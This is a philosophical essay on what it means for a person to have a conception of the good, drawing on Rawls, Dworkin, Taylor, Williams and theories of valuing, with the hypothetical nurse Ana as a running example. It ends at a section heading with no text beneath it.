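# What It Means to Have a Conception of the Good, and What It Shows About What People Value and Want

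## What a conception of the good is

A conception of the good is a person's more or less ordered set of final ends, attachments and convictions about what makes a life worthwhile. A final end is something a person pursues or cares about for its own sake. If a student works in a bar to earn money for a piano, and wants the piano because she loves to play, only playing is a final end. The American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) popularized the idea. He asked what principles should govern a society whose members have lasting, sincere disagreements about religion, morality and how to live, and he needed a way to describe what each member pursues without judging who is right.

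Liberal political thought now relies heavily on the idea of a conception of the good. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) ties freedom of thought, conscience and association to people's need to form, revise and pursue such a conception. Other writers debate whether a government may favour one conception over another, and most of them assume that everyone has one. It is less clear what must be true of a person for her to have one, or what we could conclude from that about her values, wants or interests.

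### Rawls's definition

Rawls's most compact definition of a conception of the good is "an ordered family of final ends and aims" that specifies what a person takes to be of value in human life, or what she regards as a fully worthwhile life. *Conception of the good* (Mandle and Reidy, 2014), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, quotes this definition from "Justice as Fairness", the late restatement of his theory. His earlier article with nearly the same title, *Justice as Fairness* (Rawls, 1985), lists the parts more fully.

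For Rawls, a conception of the good starts with a "more or less determinate scheme" of final ends. It also includes attachments to other people and loyalties to groups and associations. Because we love these people and groups, he argues, their flourishing is part of our conception of the good too. A father's conception includes how his daughter's life goes, even if she moves abroad and he rarely sees her. So although Rawls also describes a conception of the good as a view of one's own "rational advantage", he warns against reading that phrase narrowly.

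He is vague about the ordering. It could be a strict ranking of ends, a set of weights, or just a settled readiness to give up one thing for another when one can't have both. The words "more or less determinate" suggest the weakest of these readings, which is also the only one with much chance of fitting most people.

The last component in Rawls's account is a religious, philosophical or moral view of our relation to the world, which explains why our ends and attachments matter. Two volunteers might sit with the dying in the same hospice, one because she believes she is serving God, and the other because she thinks nobody should die alone and that there is nothing further to believe. They share an end and do the same work, but on Rawls's account their conceptions of the good differ.

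Rawls also ascribes two abilities to every citizen, which he calls the moral powers. One is the capacity for a sense of justice: the ability to understand, apply and act from the public principles that set fair terms of cooperation. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, the ability to form, revise and rationally pursue one. He then makes a further claim, that persons at any given time also have a particular conception that they try to achieve. The ability does not guarantee the possession. Someone may be perfectly able to learn Portuguese and speak none, and someone may be able to form a conception of the good while having, for now, only a muddle of habits and wishes. (Rawls holds as well that people have a highest-order interest in developing and exercising the two powers, which needs an argument of its own.)

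### Plans of life and deliberative rationality

*A Theory of Justice* links a person's conception of the good to their plan of life. Rawls took the idea of a plan from the philosopher Josiah Royce, who thought of a person as a human life lived according to a plan and held that people say who they are by describing their purposes and causes. Rawls makes a bolder claim, that the rational plan for a person determines that person's good.

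Rawls identifies a person's rational plan in two steps. First, the plan must satisfy some principles of rational choice, which he illustrates with holidays. One principle is to choose the most effective means to a given end. Another is to choose Paris over Rome if Paris offers everything you want from Rome and something more. A third is to choose Paris if the two cities offer the same things but Paris gives you a better chance of some of them and no worse a chance of the rest. These principles rule out many plans but don't rank those that remain. The second step selects the remaining plan that the person herself would choose with "deliberative rationality", an idea Rawls adapts from the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick. She would know all the relevant facts, reason without error, imagine vividly what carrying out each plan would be like, and be under no illusion about what she really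 wants. The plan she would then choose determines her real good. A person who does her best with the information she has follows a "subjectively rational" plan, which may still miss her real good through no fault of hers.

Rawls stresses that a person can have a rational plan of life without constantly calculating. A plan is a hierarchy, and we fill in its lower levels only when they matter. We know that we will want to eat next year, for example, but we choose the meal when we see the menu. We should deliberate only as long as the likely improvement is worth the effort. Even an aversion to deliberating is rational in someone who is ready to accept the consequences. A lucky few, or a whole lucky society, might be spontaneously inclined to live as they would have chosen to with deliberative rationality.

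Rawls even says that a decision to have no plan, and to let things come as they may, is "still theoretically a plan". His point is that drifting, like any other course, may be rational or irrational, and the remark is sensible for that purpose. But it is very weak evidence that everyone has a conception of the good. If having no plan counts as having one, then everybody trivially has a plan, and we learn nothing about what the drifter cares about.

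Rawls's text supports treating a person's conception of the good as the one they actually hold, mistakes included, and the rational plan as a standard for judging it. He says that when a person's plan is rational, the real and the apparent good coincide, which makes sense only if they can also differ. Mandle and Reidy write that the rational plan "determines – or reveals" a person's conception of the good. These are different claims, and one of Rawls's own examples counts against the first. He imagines a mathematician who sets out to prove that pi is an algebraic number, which is impossible. With full information the man would drop the project, so it has no place in his rational plan. Yet it may be what he has lived for. If the rational plan determined his conception of the good, the proof would never have been part of that conception, which is hard to believe.

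### The comprehensive doctrine

In his later work, Rawls treated a person's conception of the good as part of a comprehensive doctrine, a religious, philosophical or moral outlook through which the person orders and understands their ends. Mandle and Reidy explain that such a doctrine includes ideals of character, friendship and family as well as views about what has value. It is fully comprehensive if it covers all recognised values and virtues and organises them into a system. Catholicism and thoroughgoing utilitarianism are natural examples. Many people's outlooks are only partly comprehensive.

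The change came about because Rawls had come to think that free institutions will always produce several reasonable doctrines that contradict one another. *Rawls on political liberalism* (2011) reproduces a passage from his *Political Liberalism* that describes this plurality as "the normal result of the exercise of human reason" under such institutions. Rawls therefore wanted principles of justice that people could accept from within quite different doctrines. In *Public Reason Revisited*, he says it is central to political liberalism that citizens affirm both a comprehensive doctrine and a political conception, meaning a shared view of justice for their common institutions.

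The older idea stayed in the theory. Rawls's summary of *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* lists five ideas of the good, with separate entries for "goodness as rationality", the account built on rational plans, and for the comprehensive conceptions of the good that a just society permits. Adding a doctrine does, however, make a conception of the good look more demanding. A plan of life needs aims and some way of fitting them together over time, while a doctrine needs beliefs about why the aims are worth having, and many people who are busy pursuing their aims could not state any such beliefs. Rawls says that a conception "normally" consists of the parts he lists, which leaves room for people who lack some of them, though he does not say how many they can lack.

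### Dworkin's beer drinker

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1978) says outright in *Liberalism* that each person follows a more or less articulate conception of what gives value to life. The scholar who prizes contemplation has one. So does the man who watches television with a beer in his hand and likes to say that this is the life, although he has thought about it less and could not describe or defend his view as well.

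In his essay, Dworkin argues that a government treats its citizens as equals only if its decisions do not rest on the superiority of one conception of the good life over another. If only reflective people had such conceptions, this principle would protect professors and monks but not the beer drinker on his sofa. Dworkin extends the protection to everyone by treating how well people can articulate their conceptions as a matter of degree.

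The motive is decent, but it isn't evidence. Dworkin offers the beer drinker as an illustration, but the man's favourite remark is ambiguous. He may mean that evenings like this are what a life is for, or only that he is comfortable, in which case he is reporting a mood. It would help to know whether he would turn down a better-paid job that took his evenings away, and whether he would think he had lost something important if he accepted it. Dworkin also says that each person *follows* a conception, which is stronger than having one, since it implies that the conception partly guides what the person does.

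### An assumption about citizens, or a description of people

Rawls and Dworkin are doing different things here. Rawls says his picture of the person comes from "idealizing and simplifying". To focus on what terms of cooperation suit free and equal citizens, he assumes people who can cooperate fully over a whole life, setting aside disabilities and mental disorders severe enough to prevent this. In a footnote, he distinguishes his conception of the person, which is normative, from any account of human nature that natural science or social theory might give. He made a similar correction in the preface to the revised *A Theory of Justice*. The first edition had left it unclear whether his list of "primary goods", the things citizens need whatever their ends, depended on human psychology alone or also on a moral ideal of the person. In the preface, he says it also depends on the ideal.

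Used in this way, the statement that every citizen has a conception of the good works like the legal presumption that everyone knows the law. Courts have reasons to presume this, but it is not a finding about what people know. Similarly, a survey in which half the respondents could name no final end would not directly refute Rawls, and citing Rawls would not show that a particular neighbour or patient has a conception of the good. The presumption still has limits, because if hardly anyone resembled the citizen in the theory, principles designed for that citizen would protect interests that few people had.

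Dworkin's sentence reads as a description of a familiar kind of man and how he spends his evenings. Whether it is true depends on what goes on in such men's minds.

### Ana

Suppose a woman called Ana works nights as a nurse, sings in a choir, cares for her brother and buys lottery tickets. She has never said, to anyone or to herself, what makes life worthwhile.

Four facts about Ana are easy to confuse:

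- **What she thinks good.** She may believe that a life of scholarship is a fine thing and feel no pull towards it whatever.
- **What she values.** Valuing something means being emotionally and motivationally invested in it and treating it as a source of reasons. If Ana turns down overtime to get to rehearsal, and minds when the altos come in flat, she probably values the singing. Philosophers disagree about whether she must also judge it good.
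- **What she wants.** At four in the morning she may want a cigarette and wish that she didn't.
- **What is good for her.** Regular sleep would do her good whether or not she gives it a thought.

Rawls's account involves all four. He describes final ends as things we want to realise for their own sake, so they involve wanting. A conception of "what is valuable in human life" sounds like a judgment. Attachments involve affection and devotion, and so valuing, while his account of the rational plan is a theory of what is good for a person. In someone who had deliberated perfectly, the four might coincide, and it would matter little which one a philosopher meant. Ana has not deliberated perfectly, so we need an argument to infer any one of these facts about her from another.

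Whether Ana has a conception of the good must depend on facts about her as she is now. Her capacity to form one is not enough, for the reason already given. Nor is the plan she would choose with full information, since that plan might include taking up botany, and she has no interest in plants. She needs some final ends or attachments, and she seems to have at least one, since it would be strange to suppose that she looks after her brother as a means to something else. Her reason for buying lottery tickets is less clear. She may want a chance of paying for his care or a pleasant minute of daydreaming, or she may buy them just out of habit.

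She also needs some ordering among her ends. If her brother fell ill on the night of a concert, she might go to him without hesitation and regret missing the concert afterwards. A steady pattern of such choices would be an ordering even if she had never put it into words. The outlook that gives her ends their significance is the hardest part to find. If asked why her brother matters so much, she might say that you look after your own, and mean it as a view about how people should live. Or she might shrug and say that he's her brother. In that case, on a strict reading of Rawls, she has ends and attachments but no conception of the good, while on Dworkin's looser account she has one but describes it badly.

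## Explicit and implicit conceptions

If Ana has a conception of the good, it is implicit. She has never stated one, so we can only attribute one to her based on what she does, feels and thinks. An explicit conception is easier to check, because the person can state it and would accept it as hers. With an implicit one, we first have to settle what would make the attribution true. Philosophers' work on belief and on the good suggests four tests, which give different results for Ana.

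### Four tests

The avowal test identifies a person's conception of the good by what she sincerely says. In its strict form, she must be able to state the conception unprompted, which Ana can't do. In a looser form, she only needs to agree with it if someone else states it. Ana would certainly agree that her brother matters more than the choir. But after a good concert and some wine, she might also agree that music is the highest thing in human life, even though nothing else about her suggests that she believes this.

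Sincere people can also act against what they say. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* opposes the view that people believe only what they say or consciously judge. We normally suppose that people say what they believe and act on their beliefs. The paper argues that these can't both always be true, because some people assert something, endorse it on reflection and still act as though it were false. For example, a man who sincerely says that family is everything would pass the avowal test even if he hadn't called his mother in months.

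The disposition test asks whether someone already tends to act and react as a person with that conception would. Schwitzgebel (2010) defends a view of belief along these lines in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. He builds on Gilbert Ryle, who thought that a single belief involves many tendencies. Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so without hesitation, agree when others say it, and skate warily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief also lists feelings, such as the surprise a believer would feel on finding out that she was wrong. Ana does well on this test because her choices and regrets already fit those of someone who puts her brother first and the choir second.

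Buss (2022), in *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency*, gives a good reason to expect people not to mention their ideals. She argues that we all have personal ideals, such as being a good enough daughter, friend or neighbour, and that we usually take them on without noticing. A woman with the ideal of being a good enough daughter sees her mother's illness as a reason to help, and as requiring some real effort from her. The ideal explains why she sees the illness this way, but it is not one of her reasons, and her attention is on her mother. Buss thinks people mostly tell themselves "a good daughter would never do that" when they don't fully hold the ideal. If so, the fact that Ana doesn't mention an ideal of sisterhood is no evidence that she lacks one, though it doesn't follow that her ideals form an ordered whole.

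A third test, drawn from Rawls's account of deliberative rationality, is whether Ana would arrive at the conception if she thought about her life with full information and without mistakes. As the botany example showed, the result may be a life that holds no interest for her now. Critics of full-information theories also object that Ana would have to take up incompatible outlooks to know vividly what it is like to be a nun, a mother of five and a professional gambler, and that it is unclear why the resulting woman's views should count as Ana's. The test is also very easy to pass, because anyone who can deliberate would arrive at some conception. Passing it therefore shows little beyond the capacity that Rawls ascribes to every citizen.

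Finally, under the interpretation test, a person has a conception of the good if it belongs to the best account of their life as a whole. The test adapts the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that to have a belief is to behave in a pattern that attributing the belief helps to reveal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heddy boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on provisions. These actions make sense together if she believes a hurricane may be coming.

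Ana's life can be interpreted in more than one way. She may live for the people who need her, including her patients, her brother and a choir short of altos, or she may live for music and otherwise do what she owes to other people. If the two readings fit equally well, Dennett would accept that there may be no fact about which is correct. Interpreters also tend to find more order in a person's values than there is. A biographer might notice that Ana has always lived within a mile of a river, but rivers might mean nothing to her.

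The tests come apart when we apply them to particular claims about Ana:

| Claim about Ana's conception | Avowal | Dispositions | Ideal deliberation | Best interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her brother comes before the choir | Yes, if someone asks | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| People should look after their own | Only if she would say so and mean it | Unclear, since plain affection would look the same | Possibly | Possibly |
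| She lives for people who need her | She might laugh at the idea | In part | Unknown | Yes, on one of two readings |
| Botany is worth her time | No | No | Yes, if full information would win her over | No |

### Retrieving a conviction or forming one

Suppose a friend asks Ana what makes life worthwhile, and after a pause she says, "Being some use to somebody." She may have believed this for years, or she may have begun to believe it during the pause. Robert Audi distinguished these two cases in his 1994 essay *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe*. A dispositional belief is one that a person holds even when she isn't thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous, although the thought rarely crosses his mind. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief when the question comes up. A woman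 asked whether an elephant would fit in her kitchen would say no at once, but she probably didn't hold that belief before she was asked.

Some philosophers would say that she did believe it implicitly, because she could derive it so quickly from other things she believed. But quickness is a matter of degree, so this criterion gives no sharp line between what someone believes and what she could work out. In *Doxasticism*, Audi (2019) argues that the mind forms far fewer beliefs and other attitudes than philosophers have commonly supposed. If he is right, we shouldn't presume that Ana had a philosophy of life all along just because she produced one when her friend asked.

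The speed and confidence of Ana's answer don't show that she already held this view, since she was equally quick about the elephant. She already held it if it affected her feelings or choices before the friend asked. For example, she may have long felt low on days when she was no help to anyone, and once refused an easier job at a private clinic because the patients there hardly needed a nurse. In that case her answer describes a conviction she already had. But if nothing in her past fits the answer, and she would have been just as happy to say "having people around you", then she made it up on the spot, though it may still be her view from now on.

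So putting a conception into words can report some parts of it and create others. Ana was attached to her brother before anybody asked, and that attachment probably already took priority over the choir. Her general view of why these things matter is the part she is most likely to have invented.

A report that only repeated what Ana could already say would be pointless. Pettit (1998) considers the same difficulty in philosophy, where writers claim to articulate what everyone already believes. Their account has to be familiar enough to be faithful to those beliefs and unfamiliar enough to tell people something. He argues that if we define beliefs by behaviour alone, we can't meet the demand for familiarity, because everyone will turn out to believe every necessary truth. A necessary truth holds whatever happens, so nobody's behaviour can conflict with it. Similarly, behaviour is a poor guide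 to some convictions about the good because it may not distinguish a principle about looking after your own from fondness for a brother. But a report on Ana's conception could meet both of Pettit's demands, since she might remember the clinic and the low days perfectly well and never have noticed what they had in common.

### Taylor on strong evaluation

The philosopher Charles Taylor thinks that putting a commitment into words can change it. His essay *What Is Human Agency?* (1977) distinguishes two ways of assessing our own desires. In weak evaluation, we only ask which desire we would rather satisfy, as when choosing between two cakes. In strong evaluation, we judge the desires themselves to be worthy or base, brave or cowardly. A man who suppresses a cruel joke because his boss is present is evaluating weakly. If he suppresses it because he doesn't want to be someone who enjoys cruelty,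 he is evaluating strongly, and he would still have that reason if the boss left.

In *Sources of the Self* (1989), Taylor argues that nobody can do without a framework of such distinctions, although many people never spell theirs out. Everyone would then have an implicit conception of the good, which would include both ends and some sense of which ends deserve pursuit. Yet he also holds that articulating what we care about "does not leave its object unchanged". Ana may start counting the evenings with her brother if she begins to describe them as a duty, or notice how often the two of them laugh if she thinks of them as family life. Taylor also holds that a person can misdescribe what she cares about, so not every description will do.

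Faithful descriptions and distortions both alter what they describe, so we need a way to tell them apart. Scripter (2013), in *Moral Articulacy*, treats the notion of articulation as the key to Taylor's moral philosophy, but complains that Taylor leaves it "woefully under-articulated". The most promising approach is to look backwards, as with Audi's distinction. A faithful description should make sense of what Ana felt before she had it, including feelings that puzzled her at the time. If it fits only what she has felt since, she has probably talked herself into it.

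It is also doubtful that everyone evaluates strongly. Ana may flinch at a spiteful remark she was about to make without thinking about higher and lower motives. Taylor needs the flinch to be an evaluation already, but a critic could say it is only the raw material for one. To support counting the flinch as an evaluation, Scripter quotes the philosopher Annette Baier, who observed that conscience need not be put into words. Baier suspected that the intellectuals who insist on tidying other people's consciences may be the muddled ones. Even if she is right, a person can have many strong evaluations without ranking them. Ana may despise both spite and cowardice without knowing which is worse.

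### Ground projects and the task of ordering

Bernard Williams, the British moral philosopher, did not require people to put as much into words as Taylor did. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), he describes ground projects, which largely give a person's life its meaning and give her a reason to go on living. They rest on desires that are not merely conditional on her being alive. Ana wants lunch tomorrow only if she will be alive then, but wanting to see her brother settled gives her a reason to stay alive. Williams thought that most people have a cluster of such projects, and that only losing all or most of them would take away the point of going on. The projects can be ordinary, and he even took it as a good sign if a person never wonders what her life means.

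Ground projects are therefore well suited to people like Ana. We would find hers by asking what losses would leave her wondering why she should carry on. The answer may be her brother and perhaps the choir, but almost certainly not the lottery tickets. This version of the disposition test has the advantage of separating deep concerns from mere habits. But Williams's projects need not come in any order, and he does not show that everyone has them, since some people carry on because they are used to it.

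Rosati (2006), in *Preference-Formation and Personal Good*, argues that we need to order our desires because we have more than we can satisfy. Money is limited, we live only once, and some pursuits are no longer open to us as we age. Without some selection and ordering, she argues, we would satisfy few or none of our desires, and we could not live recognisably good lives or function well as autonomous beings. Our practical task is therefore to form "a coherent, stable, and attractive ordering of aims", which is to develop a conception of our good. Like Rawls, she thinks such a conception includes some story about why the aims are worthwhile, but she leaves out the moral elements of his account.

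Treating a conception of the good as a task explains how it can concern everyone even if not everyone has one. We all face scarcity, but some of us may not have dealt with it. Parents can start the task before their child is aware of it. Much of Rosati's essay is about how good parenting shapes a child's preferences and gives her a sense of her own worth, without which she would see little reason to pursue anything for herself. An adult may therefore live by an ordering that she did not deliberately make and cannot describe.

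Rosati's argument makes it likely that anyone whose life goes tolerably well has *some* ordering. Its weak point is that the ordering can come from our circumstances. The hospital rota, the rent and her brother's appointments fill most of Ana's week, and a visitor could easily mistake this timetable for a ranking of what she cares about. We would learn more if the rota changed. If she used her first free evenings for choir practice, the ordering would be at least partly hers. We would have less reason to think so if she spent them on whatever came up.

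### Lives without a plan or a story

Charles Larmore, an American philosopher, thinks it is a mistake to want a plan of life at all. In *The Idea of a Life Plan* (1999), he argues that happiness comes less often from the good we have reason to pursue than from the good "that befalls us unexpectedly". Suppose Ana joined the choir to keep a friend company, and singing became the great pleasure of her life. She could not have planned for that pleasure, because she didn't know singing would bring it. An account that makes her good depend on a plan therefore leaves out one of the best things that happened to her.

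Rawls could answer that a plan may be sketchy, and that a sensible planner leaves room for surprises. That answers complaints about excessive detail, but not Larmore's objection that an unexpected good can change our minds about what is worth having, and so overturn the plan's main aims as well as its details. A better reply is to give up the life plan and keep the conception of the good. Ana can care about things today without a plan for the next forty years, and her present ends may be real and definite even if another stroke of luck would change them.

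In *Against Narrativity* (2004), the British philosopher Galen Strawson rejects both the claim that people naturally experience their lives as stories and the claim that they ought to. He calls himself Episodic. He knows that he is the same human being he was as a child, but he has little sense that the self he is now was there then, or will be there in the further future. Other people, whom he calls Diachronic, do have this sense. Strawson thinks that happy-go-lucky lives, in which people see what comes along, are among the best there are. If he is right, many people may live well with no view of their lives as a whole. He relies largely on his own experience and on writers he takes to be like him, so his essay is better evidence that such people exist than that they are common.

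An Episodic person can still love her friends and care more about music than money. Strawson himself insists on a similar point, that the past can shape what a person does now without her dwelling on it, as years of practice shape a musician's playing. His argument is therefore compatible with her having ends and attachments, and perhaps a ranking of them. She might have no conviction about what would make her own life as a whole worthwhile. But Rawls's definition also allows for a view of what is valuable in human life, and she could hold such a view without any interest in her own life story.

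Both replies defend the idea of a conception of the good by requiring less for someone to have one. It no longer has to involve a plan or a story, and Buss and Williams also drop the requirement that it be stated. We could keep removing requirements until everyone counted as having a conception of the good.

### The cost of a weak test and of a strong one

Everyone passes a weak test that requires only that a person would settle on some aims after ideal deliberation, or that an ingenious biographer could find a theme in her life. But under that test, saying that Ana has a conception of the good means little more than that she does things on purpose. We can't infer that she has settled priorities, or that she would lose something important if the government made her singing illegal.

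A strong test would require Ana to have final ends, a stable ordering of them and an outlook that explains their worth, and to be able to state all three. Anyone who passed would have told us a lot about herself. But Ana fails, and so does Dworkin's beer drinker. Many others probably fail too, though how many is an empirical question. If we used this test, Dworkin's principle would leave all of them unprotected.

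We can escape this dilemma if we stop asking for a single yes or no, as we can with belief. A small child learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" before she really understands it, and comes to understand it gradually. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggests that at some stage she half believes it. She can rule out some of the possibilities in which her father is not a doctor, but not yet all of them.

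We can describe Ana's conception in the same way, by what it rules out, such as a job in another country that would mean leaving her brother. It doesn't settle whether she should give up the choir for a promotion, and perhaps nothing about her settles that yet. So her conception is partial but still informative, and we could be wrong about it. If she took the job abroad without reluctance, we would have to withdraw the claim that her conception rules it out.

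Schwitzgebel's view of belief suits such cases because it allows a person to have only some of the tendencies that go with a belief. Moore and Botterill (2023) reject that view in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. If they are right, a half-formed conviction may not simply be an incomplete set of tendencies. Ana's attachments don't depend on who is right, because loving her brother involves more than believing something about him. The dispute matters more for her outlook, which consists largely of beliefs.

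A conception can also contain conflicts without being incomplete. Buss argues that our efforts to be coherent make our ideals more definite, but that the ideals also limit how coherent we can be. Each commitment applies whatever the others require. If Ana's brother has a crisis while a patient on her ward is dying, she may be clear that she has to be in both places. A ranking that let her leave the patient without misgivings would remove the conflict, but she would have to care less about her patients to have it. So when someone can't say which of two ends comes first, we shouldn't assume that part of her conception is missing.

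A reasonable minimum for a partial conception of the good is one final end or attachment that persists for a while and leads the person to turn down things she would otherwise want. Ana easily meets this minimum, and the beer drinker meets it if he would refuse better-paid work to keep his evenings free. A man who does whatever his companions are doing, enjoys it, and would drop any of it tomorrow without regret does not meet it. He has wants, and he might form a conception of the good one day, but he doesn't have one now. On this view, the claim that "everyone has a conception of the good" could be false, and a writer who relies on it has to say how much of a conception everyone is supposed to have.

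### The grass counter

The requirements so far concern how a person holds her ends and don't restrict what those ends are. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagines an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls accepts that this man's good is a life that gives counting an especially prominent place, even though he thinks people generally take more pleasure in an activity the more skill and complexity it involves, a tendency he calls the Aristotelian Principle. The principle gives us reason to expect that hardly anyone will live for counting grass, but not to conclude that a person who does has made a mistake.

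Rawls says that we would first look for other explanations of the case. Perhaps the man acquired a fear of people early in life and counts grass to avoid them. Counting would then be only a means to being left alone. Rawls lets the description stand only if the man enjoys counting, enjoys nothing else and cannot change. We therefore need better evidence that a strange end is someone's end, but its strangeness doesn't disqualify it. Buss is similarly permissive about ideals, since nothing she says rules out a woman who is committed to being a good enough member of the Mafia.

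The grass counter's ends are much better ordered than Ana's, since he has only one. If order were all that mattered, he would have a conception of the good and she would have at most a fragment of one. But it also matters what he sees in the counting. If he says that there is nothing good about it but he can't stop, he is describing a compulsion, and we have no reason to call it his conception of the good. He might instead say that a lawn is beautiful and that somebody ought to know exactly how much of it there is. Most of us would find that very odd, but he would have told us what he thinks makes his life worthwhile, and Ana has not.

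## Valuing, judging good and wanting

Suppose singing has a place in Ana's conception of the good. Whether we can infer that she values singing and wants to sing depends on how these attitudes are related. Philosophers disagree about that, largely because they disagree about what valuing is. Some treat it as a belief, some as a desire about one's own desires, and some as an emotional attachment.

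### Watson on valuing as thinking good

The philosopher Gary Watson once held that to value something is to think it good. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) wanted to explain how a kleptomaniac can steal intentionally but not freely. His answer relies on the fact that "what he most wants" can mean either what the kleptomaniac desires most strongly or what he values most. The kleptomaniac acts on his strongest desire, and this stops him from doing what he values most.

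Watson takes the distinction from Plato and contrasts it with a view he associates with David Hume. On Hume's view, we use reason to work out how to get what we want, but not to determine what is worth wanting. On Plato's view, we also use reason to judge how good each outcome would be, and these judgments move us to act. Watson therefore holds that thinking something good brings a desire for it. But we can also desire things that we don't think are good at all. He imagines a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The player sees no value in the injury, not even a small value that his scruples outweigh.

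A lasting desire can be like this too. Watson describes one man who believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil, and another who sees some value in sex but decides that a celibate life would be more fulfilling. Both abstain, but only the second thinks he has given up something good.

These examples show that we can't identify someone's values by looking at what she wants. Ana may want to eat because she is hungry, because she needs the nourishment or because she enjoys food. Guilt doesn't reliably show what someone values either. Watson points out that someone raised to think divorce wicked may still be averse to it after she stops seeing any reason to stay married. He classes her aversion with hunger, because it persists whatever she judges.

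A desire can also temporarily influence a person's judgment. If Ana calls music the highest thing in life after a good concert and some wine, but thinks otherwise the rest of the time, Watson would not count this among her values. He suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He admits that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have articulate conceptions of the good, but he thinks we all have some fairly long-term aims and some principles that we are willing to defend.

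On this account, we could easily infer Ana's values from her conception of the good, and her wants from her values. If she were never inclined to act on one of these values, we would have to withdraw the claim that she held it. But Watson gave up the account. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, quotes Watson's 1987 admission that his earlier work "conflates valuing with judging good". Watson had come to think that judging something good isn't always connected with motivation. Ana's admiration for scholarship, for example, doesn't motivate her at all.

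### Frankfurt and Lewis on wanting to want

If valuing is not a judgment, perhaps it is a special kind of desire. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt had already described a suitable kind, the second-order desire, which is a desire about one's own desires. He imagines two drug addicts who always give in to their cravings. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants to be moved by his desire to abstain. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may plan cleverly how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be moved by his craving.

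A person with a second-order desire may want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt describes a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it and may not yet have any desire for it. Frankfurt therefore distinguishes second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move her all the way to action. Normally, a person can have a second-order volition only about a desire she already has.

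Watson objects that second-order desires are just more desires. If Ana wants a cigarette and wants not to want one, we still need to know why the second desire is more truly her own. She might not care which of them prevails. Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment to one desire settles the question, but Watson finds this arbitrary. He also thinks Frankfurt misdescribes how people deliberate. When Ana decides whether to go to rehearsal, she asks whether it is worth going, and hardly ever whether she wants her desire to go to be the one she acts on.

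Frankfurt later gave more attention to caring. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), he describes a person who cares about something as invested in it, so that she stands to gain or lose depending on how it does. Caring also has to last for some time, whereas a desire can be momentary. This account describes Ana's attachment to her brother much better than a hierarchy of desires does, since she is anxious when he is ill and has probably never considered whether she wants to want him to recover.

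The American philosopher David Lewis proposed the simplest theory of valuing that uses second-order desires, which is that valuing something is just desiring to desire it. In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, Lewis (1989) defines a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, so he needed an account of valuing that did not mention value. Explaining valuing as believing something to be a value would have made his definition circular.

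Lewis's theory gives a good result for the cigarette, which Ana wants but wishes she didn't want. It also allows someone to value a thing without wanting it. If a man who has lost his faith wishes he still wanted to pray, then on this theory he values prayer. But Frankfurt's physician is a problem for the theory, because he wants to want the drug and it would be absurd to say that he values it. Lewis's defenders could exclude him by counting only people who want the desire for its own sake, since the physician wants it to help him in his work.

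Singing is a harder case, because Ana may have no desires about her desire to sing. But if the idea of a pill that painlessly removed her love of music horrified her, we could reasonably say that she wants to go on wanting to sing. Watson similarly observes that most of us would be sorry to lose our hunger and get our nourishment from tasteless capsules, which suggests that we value having the appetite as well as satisfying it.

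According to Jahn and Beck (2023) in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, Michael Bratman, another American philosopher of action, holds that a person values something when she desires it and has a policy of treating that desire as justifying what she does. Ana might have such a policy about her desire to attend rehearsals, since she keeps time free for them on principle, but she has none about her desire for cigarettes.

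### Smith, Scheffler and the Icelandic sagas

The philosopher Michael Smith took the opposite approach to Lewis, writing in 1992 that "valuing is believing valuable". He tries to avoid the circle by explaining this belief in terms of reasons. Jahn and Beck report that, for Smith, to believe something valuable is to believe that we have a normative reason (a consideration that counts in favour of acting) to act in certain ways towards it. A rational person who believes this will normally also want to act, but exhaustion or weakness of will can remove the desire and leave the belief. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects his earlier account of how we can criticise what people want for its own sake and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

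Samuel Scheffler, an American political philosopher, thinks that accounts like Smith's leave out our emotional vulnerability to the things we value. In his 2010 essay *Valuing*, he sets out four conditions for valuing something for its own sake, which Kubala lists:

1. The person believes that the thing is good, valuable or worthy.
2. She is susceptible to a range of emotions about it, depending on how things go.
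3. She is disposed to experience these emotions as appropriate.
4. She is disposed to treat certain considerations about it as reasons for action when she deliberates.

Ana easily meets the last three conditions for valuing singing, because it bothers her when the altos sing flat, she isn't embarrassed that it does, and she turns down overtime to attend rehearsals. Nobody has asked her whether she also *believes* that singing is valuable, so that is less clear.

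The first condition alone is not enough. The philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir writes that judging the medieval Icelandic sagas to be valuable is different from being "emotionally and motivationally invested" in them in the way that amounts to valuing them. Someone may sincerely rank the sagas among the great works of European literature, yet never open one and feel nothing when a friend reports that a new translation is bad.

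Kubala gives a better explanation of this than inconsistency or insincerity. Valuing takes time and feeling, which are limited, while we can judge any number of things to be good. Smith could reply that this person does value the sagas a little, because she would want somebody to save the last manuscripts from a fire. But if that is enough for valuing, most of us value nearly everything in every museum. We would then need another word for the much smaller set of things that people arrange their lives around, which is what we want to know about when we ask what Ana values.

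### Rafael and the football

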